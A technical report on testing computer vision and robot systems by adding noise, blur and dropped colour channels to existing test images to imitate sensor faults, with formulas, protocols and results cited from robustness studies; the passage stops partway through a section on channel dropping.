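# Simulating Deployment Conditions with Image Augmentation at Test Time

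## What it means to simulate a deployment condition on existing test images

Simulating deployment conditions with image augmentation is a way to test computer vision systems. Testers take labelled images they already have, alter copies to imitate problems that may occur in use, such as sensor noise or fog, and measure how well the system works on the altered copies. This avoids the expense of taking and labelling new photographs. The method grew out of research on image classifiers, and engineers now use versions of it on other sensor data, including radio signals and laser scans.

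Suppose a company builds a classifier that recognises road signs through a camera behind a windscreen. The classifier gets 97% of 10,000 labelled test photographs right, and the company requires at least 95%. All the photographs were taken in daylight with a camera in good condition. Before the launch, somebody asks what would happen if the sensor grew noisy with age, or if the red channel (one of the three colour values that make up each pixel) failed. Nobody has photographs of signs from such a camera, and collecting and labelling thousands of them would take months. But the engineers can add random variation to the pixel values of their existing photographs, or set every red value to zero, which turns a sign's red ring almost black, and run the classifier again. It now gets 91% of the noisy copies right.

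The original photographs are *nominal data*: unaltered test or calibration data from the conditions for which the system was designed. The ageing sensor is a *deployment condition*, a state of the sensor, scene or environment that the system may encounter in use. The two differ by a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, list lighting, sensor hardware and recording methods among its causes, and note that standard training methods ignore it by treating training and test images as draws from one distribution. Testers create a *synthetic shift* by altering existing images with a known operation, whereas they find a *natural shift* in images that a camera captured under different conditions.

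Statisticians also sort shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change. For example, a dirty lens changes how road signs look but not what they mean. In a label shift, the classes turn up in different proportions, as when a van moves from city streets to motorways and passes fewer stop signs. In a concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes, for instance because a country gives an old sign a new meaning. Altering the pixels while keeping the labels imitates only a covariate shift.

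Augmenting existing test images covers only part of what can go wrong, because adding noise to a picture of a truck, for example, won't turn the truck over. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors, the components that watch a perception system while it runs, classifies sensor failures and changes of weather or light as covariate shift. It separates these from cases where a familiar class looks unfamiliar (an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector learned from summer pictures) and from cases where the model has no class for the object, such as a dog crossing the road.

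The original label must also still be correct after the alteration. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest setting of a well-known set of image corruptions because the damage often hides the object. If testers keep the label of a sign that nobody can read any more, the drop in performance they measure reflects both a weakness of the model and a loss of information. Mild alterations can also make a label wrong. A horizontal flip leaves a photograph clear but reverses the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left.

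### The test and the claim, in symbols

Let *f* be the model and *P* the nominal distribution, from which pairs of an image *x* and a label *y* come. An augmentation *T* has a severity *s*, the setting that fixes how strong it is, and a random part *r*, since the noise pattern differs from image to image. Applying *T* to every image from *P* gives a new distribution, *T(P)*, made up of the pairs (*T(x; s, r)*, *y*). The quantity under test is

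A(T(P)) = the probability, over P and r, that f(T(x; s, r)) = y

and the testers estimate it by the share of correct answers on N altered images. Call that share Â; in the invented case it is 91%. The company, though, wants to know A(Q), the accuracy under *Q*, the unknown distribution of images that an ageing camera will really deliver. The distance between the two splits exactly into two parts:

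A(Q) − Â = [A(Q) − A(T(P))] + [A(T(P)) − Â]

The part on the right is ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 independent images and a score of 91%, its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, and more images shrink it further. The part on the left doesn't depend on N, so adding more altered photographs wouldn't reduce it.

The model's accuracy under T(P) can differ from its accuracy under Q by at most the total variation distance between them. That distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and "the model is right" is one such event. If T(P) equals Q, the test result carries over. Otherwise the bound is of little practical use, because Q is unknown and because a faint pattern can perfectly distinguish two sets of images without affecting the model's answers. A test of accuracy only needs the model to err about equally often on both.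 Scher and Trügler (2022) acknowledge in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* that the perturbations that occur in practice may differ from the ones they modelled. Measuring the resulting difference in accuracy requires images from the real condition.

### The protocol

The procedure has six steps.

1. The testers freeze the model, together with its preprocessing and settings, so that every score belongs to the same system.
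2. They choose the augmentations and severities, and write down which deployment condition each one stands for.
3. They fix the random seeds (the starting values of the random number generator), so that the same image at the same severity always comes out the same.
4. They alter copies of the labelled test images and keep the originals.
5. They run the model on the originals and on every altered set, and score each set.
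6. They compare the scores with thresholds that they fixed before they saw any results.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) set out most of this in formal notation for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They fix a seed for each image, leave the text of the question unchanged, and run each model on 133 altered versions of the test set. They also ask the same questions without an image, a control that a road-sign classifier doesn't need. One of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores 90.2% on the MMBench test with clean images and about 42% without any. Its worst augmentation lowers its score by 30.2 points, almost two thirds of what the image contributed.

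Small choices in steps 3 to 5 affect the numbers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applies each alteration to the decoded image before the model's own normalisation, which makes sense for sensor faults because they also arise before any software processes the image. The size of the test set matters too. Saxena and colleagues count a mild augmentation as benign if it lowers the score by at most one point, but one point on their 869 MMBench questions is about nine questions, so a single result near that threshold doesn't mean much.

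Whether a model passes can depend on how the threshold is defined. Saxena and colleagues call a failure severe when accuracy drops by more than a tenth of its clean value. The road-sign classifier's drop from 97% to 91% is not severe by that rule, which allows a drop of up to 9.7 points, but it falls short of the company's own 95% minimum. Testers who choose between such rules after seeing the scores can pick the one that gives the result they want.

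Trudeau and Chowdhury (2025) applied this procedure to radio signals in *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications*. They took a published network that identifies individual transmitters by their signals and, without changing it, tested it on slices of its original test data altered to imitate channel and hardware faults. The network had been 99.7% accurate on the unaltered data. Frequency offsets and phase rotations did it little harm, while heavy noise and simulated distance did a lot. The harmful alterations all changed the power of the signal, so Trudeau and Chowdhury generated pure noise at one transmitter's power level, and the network classified the noise as that transmitter. It had learned to rely on signal power, which changes when the device moves. A score on nominal data couldn't have shown this, and the finding doesn't require T(P) to closely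 match any real Q.

### Related practices

Several other practices use the same operations, and sometimes the same name, for different ends.

Augmentation during training changes the images the model learns from. Scher and Trügler describe it as a remedy for overfitting that relates to robustness only indirectly and cannot measure it. Training and test-time augmentation interfere with each other when engineers use the same noise for both, because the score is then weak evidence of how the model handles other kinds of damage.

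In this report, "test-time augmentation" means altering test images to imitate a deployment condition and scoring each altered copy separately. Much of the literature uses the term for running a model on several altered copies of one input and averaging the predictions to get a better answer. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image model, uses it for averaging over six crops of a video.

Test-time adaptation, despite its similar name, breaks the first step of the protocol because it updates the model on unlabelled test images as they arrive. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one adaptation method five times on images with heavy zoom blur, changing only the random seed, and final accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. A test of such a system would therefore have to cover the adaptation procedure as well as the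 starting model.

An adversarial attack searches for the change that does the most damage to a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in two formulas. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world:

E over c from C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

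Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all small additive changes δ within a budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

The minimum is the right quantity if somebody is trying to fool the system. It doesn't suit an ageing sensor, whose errors aren't chosen to fool the model, because a model can have a weak point in a direction that random noise will almost never hit. Scher and Trügler argue that, for a single prediction, the distance to the nearest input that changes the answer is not a valid measure of how likely a chance disturbance is to change it.

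Fault injection is the older and broader engineering practice of stressing a system in unusual ways to see how it reacts. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) gives abnormal voltages and temperatures as examples for hardware, and unusual inputs for software. The fault need not be in an image. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig for driving systems that flips single bits in processor registers and lets the errors spread through later computations. Other tools inject faults inside a driving simulator, where a wrong detection can change the steering and therefore the next image, a feedback effect that altering stored photographs leaves out.

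Fault injection overlaps with image augmentation. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a fault injection toolkit with 41 camera routines at four severities and demonstrates it on recorded driving data, which amounts to image augmentation. The toolkit can also usefully inject faults in bursts of consecutive frames, as a loose connector might produce them.

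### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, made the practice standard. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, producing 75 corrupted versions of each image. The types are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four that imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four classed as "digital" (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Where possible, they varied the effect from image to image, for example by giving each photograph a different fog pattern. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because doing so would inflate estimates of robustness, and supplied four extra types for use during development.

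Some corruptions are harder than others, so they scaled each one by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and E_Alex(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_Alex(1, c) + … + E_Alex(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. The average gives frost and JPEG compression the same weight, although most cameras meet one of them far more often than the other. It therefore departs from the frequency-weighted definition above, and a maker with a particular condition in mind will learn more from the single rows.

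In 2019 the network ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7. On clean images it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lead over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this with a relative version of mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this version, meaning it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did.

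Those figures are now out of date. *DINOv3* reports an mCE of 19.6 for its largest model, against 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. The model's clean error of 11.6% is about 27% of AlexNet's, so the gain since AlexNet appears larger on corrupted images than on clean ones, the reverse of the 2019 pattern. This comparison is rough because the newer test used larger images and trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen network.

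Saxena and colleagues tested open vision-language models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and found drops of up to 34 points on MMBench, with the largest from resampling and geometric distortion. How severe a corruption looks to a person was a poor predictor of the drop. A strong loss of brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while frosted-glass blur at its lowest setting lowered them by 8.1. Noise can be nearly harmless. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* gave the language model GLM-5.3 a vision adapter and found that mild noise changed its accuracy by +1.85 points, with an interval from −0.12 to 3.82 that includes zero. Even a real rise in accuracy would not necessarily make a model more reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found across 13 models that mild corruption can raise accuracy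 while the probabilities behind the answers get worse, partly because some wrong answers turn into right ones through unstable changes.

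## Injected noise as a stand-in for a degraded sensor

Noise injection means adding random variation to pixel values. Testers often use it to imitate a camera that is worn, overheated or working in low light, because it takes one line of code. But real sensor noise has structure. Its size depends on the brightness of each pixel, and the camera's software changes it before anyone sees the picture. The more of this structure the tester reproduces, the better the injected noise imitates a given camera.

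### Where the noise in a photograph comes from

During an exposure, each pixel in a camera sensor absorbs photons, which free electrons, and the electronics then measure how many electrons have collected. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects 1,000 electrons on average may collect 970 in one exposure and 1,020 in the next, even if nothing in the scene changes. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so their standard deviation is the square root of the average count. Engineers call this variation shot noise, and even a perfect sensor has it because it comes from the light itself.

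The device adds its own errors. The amplifier and the converter that turn charge into a number contribute read noise, which is roughly Gaussian and has about the same size at every brightness. Heat frees electrons without any light, and this "dark current" grows with temperature and exposure time. Some pixels are defective and either always read black (dead pixels) or read far too bright (hot pixels). Pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity, which leaves a faint fixed pattern on every picture.

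The camera's software then processes the readings. Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also balances the colours, smooths away some of the noise, brightens the dark tones and often compresses the result into a JPEG file. Labelled test images have usually already been processed this way.

### The common formulas

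Write *x* for a pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), *x̃* for the altered value, and *ε* for a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The usual imitations are:

- Additive Gaussian noise: x̃ = x + σε
- Shot noise: x̃ = Poisson(ηx) / η
- Poisson-Gaussian noise: x̃ = Poisson(ηx) / η + σε
- Impulse noise: x̃ = 0 with probability ρ/2, 1 with probability ρ/2, and otherwise x
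- Speckle noise: x̃ = x + xσε

In the shot noise formula, η is the number of electrons that a white pixel represents. The computer draws a random count with mean ηx and divides it by η to recover a pixel value. Lowering η imitates a dim scene that the camera has amplified to normal brightness. The Poisson-Gaussian formula adds read noise of size σ. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to degrade satellite and aerial images, with separate values of η and σ for each channel and sensor type.

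Impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, crudely models defective pixels and transmission errors. Speckle noise grows in proportion to brightness and is typical of radar and laser images. In an ordinary camera, differences in sensitivity between pixels also produce errors proportional to brightness, but these stay the same from picture to picture.

A numerical example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Take a sensor with a read noise of 5 electrons. The variances of independent errors add up, so a pixel that collects n electrons on average has a total noise of

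√(n + 5²)

A pixel that collects 1,000 electrons has a noise of √1,025, or about 32 electrons, and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31. A pixel in shadow that collects 20 electrons has a noise of √45, or about 6.7 electrons, and a ratio of about 3. The shadow has less noise in absolute terms but is much harder to make out.

Gaussian noise with a fixed σ can't match both pixels. Setting σ to suit the bright pixel also gives the dark one a noise of 32, which is larger than its signal. Setting σ to suit the dark pixel gives the bright one a signal-to-noise ratio of about 149, almost five times too high. The table compares four formulas, each tuned to the bright pixel.

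| Noise model | Noise at 1,000 electrons | Noise at 20 electrons | Signal-to-noise ratio at 20 electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson-Gaussian (the sensor in the example) | 32 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Shot noise only | 32 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Additive Gaussian | 32 | 32 | 0.6 |
| Speckle | 32 | 0.6 | 31 |

Gaussian noise tuned this way would make a pedestrian detector look worse in shadow than the real sensor would, and speckle noise would make it look better. The original photographs also contain noise. Its variance adds to that of the injected noise, so the altered image is slightly noisier than the formula alone implies.

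### Before or after the camera's processing

The formulas describe raw sensor readings, and applying them to a finished picture can reverse the pattern of the noise. Suppose a white pixel in the example stands for 10,000 electrons, and the camera brightens dark tones by raising each reading to the power 1/2.2, a common approximation. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the noise in the finished picture is then about 1.3 for the pixel with 1,000 electrons and about 2.3 for the pixel with 20. The dark pixel is noisier in the finished picture because brightening the dark tones also amplifies their noise. A tester who applies the shot noise formula directly to the finished values instead gives the bright pixel about 2.4 times as much noise as the dark one.

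Testers can partly correct for this by undoing the brightness curve, adding the noise and applying the curve again. They can't fully undo smoothing or JPEG compression, which discard information. If they have the raw sensor files, it is better to add noise to those and then run the camera's software on them.

The same σ also gives a much harder test if the tester adds the noise after shrinking the picture rather than before. Suppose software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by averaging each block of 16 pixels. If the noise in the 16 pixels is independent, averaging cuts its σ to a quarter.

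Most networks also normalise their input by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training images. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.25, noise with a σ of 0.1 added after normalisation is equivalent to noise with a σ of only 0.025 on the original pixel scale. In this example, the noise level is uncertain by a factor of four if a report gives σ but not whether the noise was added before or after normalisation.

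Lehmann and colleagues deliberately add noise before normalisation. A deployed system has only the statistics of its training images to normalise with, so noisy input reaches the network with the wrong scaling, and they count this mismatch as part of the shift. In the channel above, noise with a σ of 0.25 would, without clipping, raise the total standard deviation from 0.25 to about 0.35, so the network would receive values spread about 41% more widely than in training. Recalculating the statistics from the noisy images would remove this effect and make the test easier than real deployment.

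They use "raw pixel space" to mean the image before normalisation, which isn't necessarily the sensor's raw readings. Adding noise there avoids the normalisation problem but doesn't by itself account for any earlier processing.

### A measured failure of additive noise

In *CSI Simulation*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen when simulated noise bypasses a device's own processing. They studied Wi-Fi receivers, which estimate how strongly each of many narrow frequency bands gets through a room. Other software uses these estimates to locate people or recognise their movements. Researchers often imitate interference by adding Gaussian noise to recorded estimates, but real interference enters earlier, at the antenna. When the total power there rises, the receiver automatically turns down its amplification, which shrinks the signal and the interference together, an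 effect that added Gaussian noise cannot reproduce at any standard deviation σ.

To test this, they recorded six receivers in two rooms with a jammer (a transmitter that interferes with the signal) on and off. They trained five types of classifier on simulated data to detect jamming and tested them on real recordings from the five receivers in one of the rooms. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random jammed example a higher score than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

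Detectors trained on data with simple additive noise averaged 0.522, and three of the five types did worse than guessing. Additive noise exaggerated the effect of jamming on signal strength, so these detectors learned the wrong boundary between clean and jammed signals. Detectors trained on real jammed recordings averaged 0.967, and those trained on data from a calibrated transformation averaged 0.904. The transformation learns from paired clean and jammed recordings how the distribution of strengths in each band changes. It then reorders the simulated values so that the bands rise and fall together, and vary over time, as they do in the real recordings.

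Bouferroum and colleagues achieved most of the improvement with a much simpler correction. When they scaled each band to its measured power before adding noise, the average AUC rose to 0.826. Reordering the values to restore the correlation between bands made the simulated signals look far more like real ones in a separate comparison, but the AUC barely changed, at 0.824. This is probably because the classifiers used only the average strength of each band, which reordering hardly affects. A simulation therefore needs to be accurate in the features the model uses, which a general measure of resemblance may not reflect.

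The study tests simulated training data from a radio sensor, so it doesn't show how far injected noise would misstate an image classifier's test score, and the figure of 0.522 doesn't measure how well noise tests work for cameras. But a similar mechanism operates in cameras with automatic exposure. Oncoming headlights make such a camera darken the whole picture, which can hide a pedestrian at the roadside. Painting a bright patch onto a stored photograph doesn't darken the rest of the picture, so the pedestrian remains visible.

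The calibrated transformation is also of limited help to a tester who has no data from the degraded sensor, because it needs a paired recording of about 15 minutes. The result applies only to the receiver's position during that recording. When Bouferroum and colleagues applied the transformation to a receiver left out of the calibration, the output's distance from the real recordings rose from 1.30 to 5.82 on their combined measure.

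### Noise across channels, pixels and frames

Testers also have to decide whether a pixel's colour channels share the same random draw. If they draw separate noise for red, green and blue, the result is coloured grain. If they add one draw to all three channels, each pixel gets lighter or darker but the differences between its channels stay the same. For a given σ, the shared draw disturbs brightness about 1.7 times as much, because averaging three independent errors reduces the standard deviation to σ/√3.

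*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) adds impulse noise by replacing whole pixels with black or white. A defective pixel on a typical colour sensor directly affects only one colour, and the camera's software then spreads the error to neighbouring pixels, so the real fault looks more like a small coloured spot.

All five formulas treat the noise in each pixel as independent, but real noise often forms patterns. A disturbance in the read-out electronics can change the brightness of a whole row, producing a stripe, and the software that fills in missing colours spreads each error over several pixels. Averaging over neighbouring pixels removes much of the independent noise but leaves stripes and blotches. Correlated noise can therefore be harder for a network to handle than independent noise at the same σ, although this depends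 on which patterns the network responds to.

Getting the noise right for each pixel separately isn't enough if these correlations are wrong. When Bouferroum and colleagues matched the distribution of every band in their radio data but left out the reordering step, the error in the correlations between bands was 21.15, slightly worse than the 19.84 for plain additive noise.

A hot pixel should appear in the same place in every test image, but the usual practice of drawing new noise for each image changes its position. To imitate a defective sensor, a tester should draw one map of bad pixels and apply it to the whole test set, then repeat the test with other maps, since no two sensors have the same defects. Shot noise and read noise change with every exposure, so drawing them separately for each image is appropriate.

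In video and robotics tests, the noise can be drawn afresh for each frame or kept as a fixed pattern across frames. Averaging k frames reduces fresh noise by a factor of √k but doesn't reduce a fixed pattern. A robot that misjudges a cup's position because of fresh noise may correct itself on the next frame, but a fixed pattern can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

In *HOG-WAM*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a robot benchmark that alters camera images before the robot's control network, or policy, processes them. Their "mixed noise" combines Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 on the 0–255 scale and speckle noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the pixel value. If the two parts are independent, the total standard deviation is about 10 for a dark pixel (value 20) and about 14 for a bright one (value 200). Shot noise in raw readings would more than triple over the same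 range. The policies they trained for this benchmark carry out 24 movements before using a new image, so one bad noise draw can affect 24 movements even if every image gets fresh noise.

The benchmark also includes an underexposure test, which multiplies every pixel value by about 0.71. A real sensor has a lower signal-to-noise ratio when it collects less light, but the test adds no noise to imitate this.

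### Clipping and severity

Pixel values can't go below black or above white, so software clips any value outside that range to the nearest limit. When the noise is weak, clipping affects only very dark and very bright areas. It slightly brightens blacks, for example, because it removes negative errors and keeps positive ones. Strong noise causes enough clipping to change the whole image.

Rossigneux and colleagues tested vision-language models with Gaussian noise at five settings, from σ = 0.1 to σ = 3.0 on a scale where the range from black to white is 1. At σ = 3.0, about 87% of mid-grey pixels become pure black or pure white, so the result is practically salt-and-pepper noise. Even at σ = 1.0, about 62% do. Few cameras that still produce a recognisable picture would behave like this, so results at these settings are better evidence about a model's breaking point than about an ageing sensor.

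Even under extreme noise, a model's score sometimes hardly falls. Rossigneux and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with their own method for speeding it up, which keeps only some of the 576 pieces into which the model divides each picture. With 144 pieces kept, its score on MM-VET, a set of open questions about images, fell from 0.320 on clean images to 0.155 at σ = 3.0. With the same set-up and noise, its score on the multiple-choice test ScienceQA-IMG fell only from 68.77% to 64.01%. As they point out, many ScienceQA questions can be answered without looking at the picture. A tester who used only that test might conclude that the model resists extreme noise. Asking the same questions without any image, as Saxena and colleagues did as a control, guards against this mistake.

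A model's score can also stay steady while its internal workings change. Rossigneux and colleagues examined an existing method that keeps the pieces of the image the model attends to most. Mild noise (σ = 0.1) replaced 87% of the method's top 15 choices, but accuracy hardly moved because the replacements came from similar parts of the image. The change began to matter when the noise was stronger or the method kept fewer pieces.

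Noise can also be so severe that a test no longer distinguishes between models. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image networks, each with a small classifier trained on clean images. Under Poisson-Gaussian noise, average accuracy on four classification datasets fell from 0.84 to 0.15 at the third of five severities and to 0.08, close to chance, at the fifth. Under motion blur at the fifth severity, average accuracy was still 0.47. The networks' rankings on clean and noisy images were almost unrelated at the third noise severity, with an agreement of 0.05 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

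That is a good reason not to choose a model for noisy conditions by its clean accuracy alone. But some of the disagreement is probably due to the low scores, since small chance differences determine the ranking when most models score close to what guessing would give.

Testers can tie severity to a real device if they have one. They photograph an evenly lit card at several brightness levels, take many frames at each level, and plot the variance of each pixel's raw value over the frames against its mean. The Poisson-Gaussian formula predicts a straight line:

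variance = mean/η + σ²

The slope gives η and the intercept gives σ. The measurement requires no labelled images, and testers can repeat it with a hot sensor or at a high amplification setting. They can then report a result for "this camera at 60 °C" instead of "severity 3". They need an old sensor to measure the effects of ageing in the same way.

### Robot policies under noise

Noise can do more harm in a robot, where errors feed back into later images, than in a classifier of single images. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They used LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated manipulation tasks each, with 50 attempts per task. They altered the camera images with the ImageNet-C corruptions and some related ones, 19 types in all, at severities 3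 to 5.

The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on the LIBERO-Spatial suite under the four types of noise.

| Policy | Clean | Gaussian, severity 3 | Gaussian, severity 4 | Gaussian, severity 5 | Shot, severity 5 | Impulse, severity 5 | Speckle, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0 | 50.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 84.4 |
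| OpenPi-0.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 92.0 | 29.8 | 24.2 | 36.0 | 77.8 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0 | 98.2 | 93.8 | 32.4 | 12.8 | 38.0 | 85.0 |
| StableVLA | 96.2 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 80.8 | 90.4 |

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 80.0% to 0.0%, while OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the same model with different fine-tuning, still succeeded in 67.8% of attempts. Both have about 7 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the gap. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the gap is also too large to be due to chance.

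Performance often drops suddenly as severity increases. OpenPi-0.5 kept 92.0% at severity 4 but only 29.8% at severity 5, so it would rank above OpenVLA-OFT in a test that stopped at severity 4 and far below it in a test of severity 5 alone. The ranking also depends on the tasks. On the LIBERO-Object suite, OpenPi-0.5 kept 58.4% under the strongest Gaussian noise, while OpenVLA-OFT kept only 21.2%. Severity levels aren't equivalent across noise types either, since speckle at severity 5 did much less damage to most policies than the other three types did.

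Fu and colleagues built their own model, StableVLA, by changing the part of VLA-Adapter that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. The new part measures how strongly the encoder's output channels vary together across the picture and turns down those that vary on their own, because objects should affect many channels at once and random noise shouldn't. They didn't train StableVLA on any of the corruptions in the test, and it kept 74.0% under the strongest Gaussian noise, against 32.4% for VLA-Adapter. Independent pixel noise probably suits this mechanism especially well, so the advantage could be smaller with a camera whose software has turned the noise into blotches.

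Fu and colleagues also added noise to the camera images of a physical two-armed robot. They used severities 2 to 4 because strong Gaussian noise had made all the comparison models fail in preliminary trials. OpenPi-0.5 succeeded in every clean attempt at picking up and placing objects, but its success rate fell by an average of 63.3 percentage points under noise. On the simulated suites, Gaussian noise at severities 3 and 4 had lowered the same model's success rate by at most about 19 points. The physical figures are rough because they come from ten attempts per setting, but the drop was at least 60 points in all four tasks.

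Dong and colleagues found a similar difference using identical noise settings in simulation and on a physical arm. Their baseline policy, FastWAM, fell from 92.08% to 78.86% over 50 simulated tasks and from 40% to 17% over four physical ones, keeping 86% of its clean success rate in simulation but less than half on the arm. Their improved policy, HOG-WAM, fell from 91.88% to 82.86% in simulation and from 59% to 24% on the arm. They trained separate policies on different tasks for the two settings, so the comparison can't show why noise did more damage on the physical robot. OpenPi-0.5 lost over 60 points from a perfect score, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that policies with a lower clean success rate have less margin for error. In both studies, software added the noise to images from working cameras, so the robots acted in a real scene with an imitated sensor fault.

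## Dropped colour channels as a stand-in for lost sensor information

Channel dropping removes one or more channels from every test image or overwrites them with a constant. Dropping a channel eliminates one kind of measurement completely, while injected noise makes each measurement less exact.

Dropping a colour channel can simulate several conditions. An earth-observation satellite may use separate detectors for each spectral band, so one band can fail while the rest keep working. A faulty cable or file reader can deliver an empty channel from a healthy sensor. In fluorescence microscopy, biologists colour different parts of a cell with different dyes and photograph each dye separately, and a laboratory may leave out a dye to save money. An engineer may also want to move a model to a cheaper sensor that lacks one band. In the last two cases, nothing is broken and the software usually has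 a record of which channel is missing.

### Colour faults in ordinary cameras

A completely blank channel is an unlikely fault in an ordinary colour camera. In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci examined a vehicle camera part by part, from the lens to the image processor, and listed how each part can fail and what the picture then looks like. Their 26 failures include rain on the lens, dead pixels and overheating, but not the loss of a single colour channel.

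The colour failures they do list look different from a dropped channel. The Bayer filter, a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters on top of the sensor, can fail, which leaves the picture with wrong colours or none. The processor can fail to fill in the two colours that each pixel didn't measure, which leaves a greenish mosaic because half the filters are green. It can also fail to correct for the lens bending each colour by a different amount, which leaves coloured fringes around objects.

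The sensor's construction helps explain why a blank channel is missing from the list. Red, green and blue pixels sit side by side on one chip and share most of the electronics that read them, so a hardware fault is more likely to affect single pixels, whole rows or the entire picture than all the red pixels and no others. A blank channel is more plausible in a camera with a separate chip for each colour, or in software that handles the colours separately and could, for example, multiply red by zero. Ceccarelli and Secci had no data on how often each failure occurs, so they can't rule out a blank channel or rank it against other faults.

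To imitate a failed Bayer filter, they turn the picture grey, as do Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*. A standard formula for the grey value is

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

The table compares this alteration with a blank red channel for three invented colours on road signs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

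| Part of the sign | Original (red, green, blue) | Red set to zero | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Blue background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.23 |
| White background | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 |

Setting the red channel to zero hardly changes the blue sign but turns white into cyan. The grey version keeps white intact but makes the red and blue parts look much alike. A classifier that uses colour to tell warning signs from blue ones could pass the test with red removed and fail the grey one, so a blank channel is a poor substitute for the colour fault that Ceccarelli and Secci consider realistic.

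They tested six car detectors on street photographs from KITTI, a public collection for research on self-driving cars. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the cars and makes few false detections. Three of the single-camera detectors scored between 87% and 89% on normal photographs. On grey photographs, most of the six scored below 10%, whereas even 500 dead pixels lowered no detector's score by more than about four points.

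Some of this drop may have causes other than lost colour. People can easily find cars in a black-and-white photograph, and one detector, Disp R-CNN, crashed on the grey images, possibly because the alteration also changed something technical, such as the file format. The greenish mosaic test has a similar problem. Several detectors scored 0% on it, and Ceccarelli and Secci explain that the simulated images were larger than the originals and some detectors couldn't process them.

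DSGN was the only detector that performed well on grey images, losing only 3% in its two-dimensional score and 19% in its three-dimensional score. But DSGN uses two cameras, and Ceccarelli and Secci altered the images from only one, so it still had a full-colour view of the road. Its result is therefore evidence about losing colour in one camera of a stereo pair.

They also tested a driving agent in a simulator with 17 different camera faults. Grey images weren't among the five worst. The agent had trained with random colour changes and none of the six car detectors had, which may explain the difference, though the tasks and models also differ. In the same simulator, some runs on straight roads succeeded with a completely black picture because the car drove straight ahead and met no obstacle. As with exam questions that a language model can answer without the picture, a good score after dropping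 every channel means that the task doesn't require the image.

### Three ways to drop a channel

Write *x* for a value in the dropped channel, μ for the channel's mean over the training images and σ for its standard deviation. The three usual variants are:

- Fill with zero: x = 0 at every pixel, so the channel is black.
- Fill with the mean: x = μ at every pixel.
- Remove the channel: the network receives one channel fewer.

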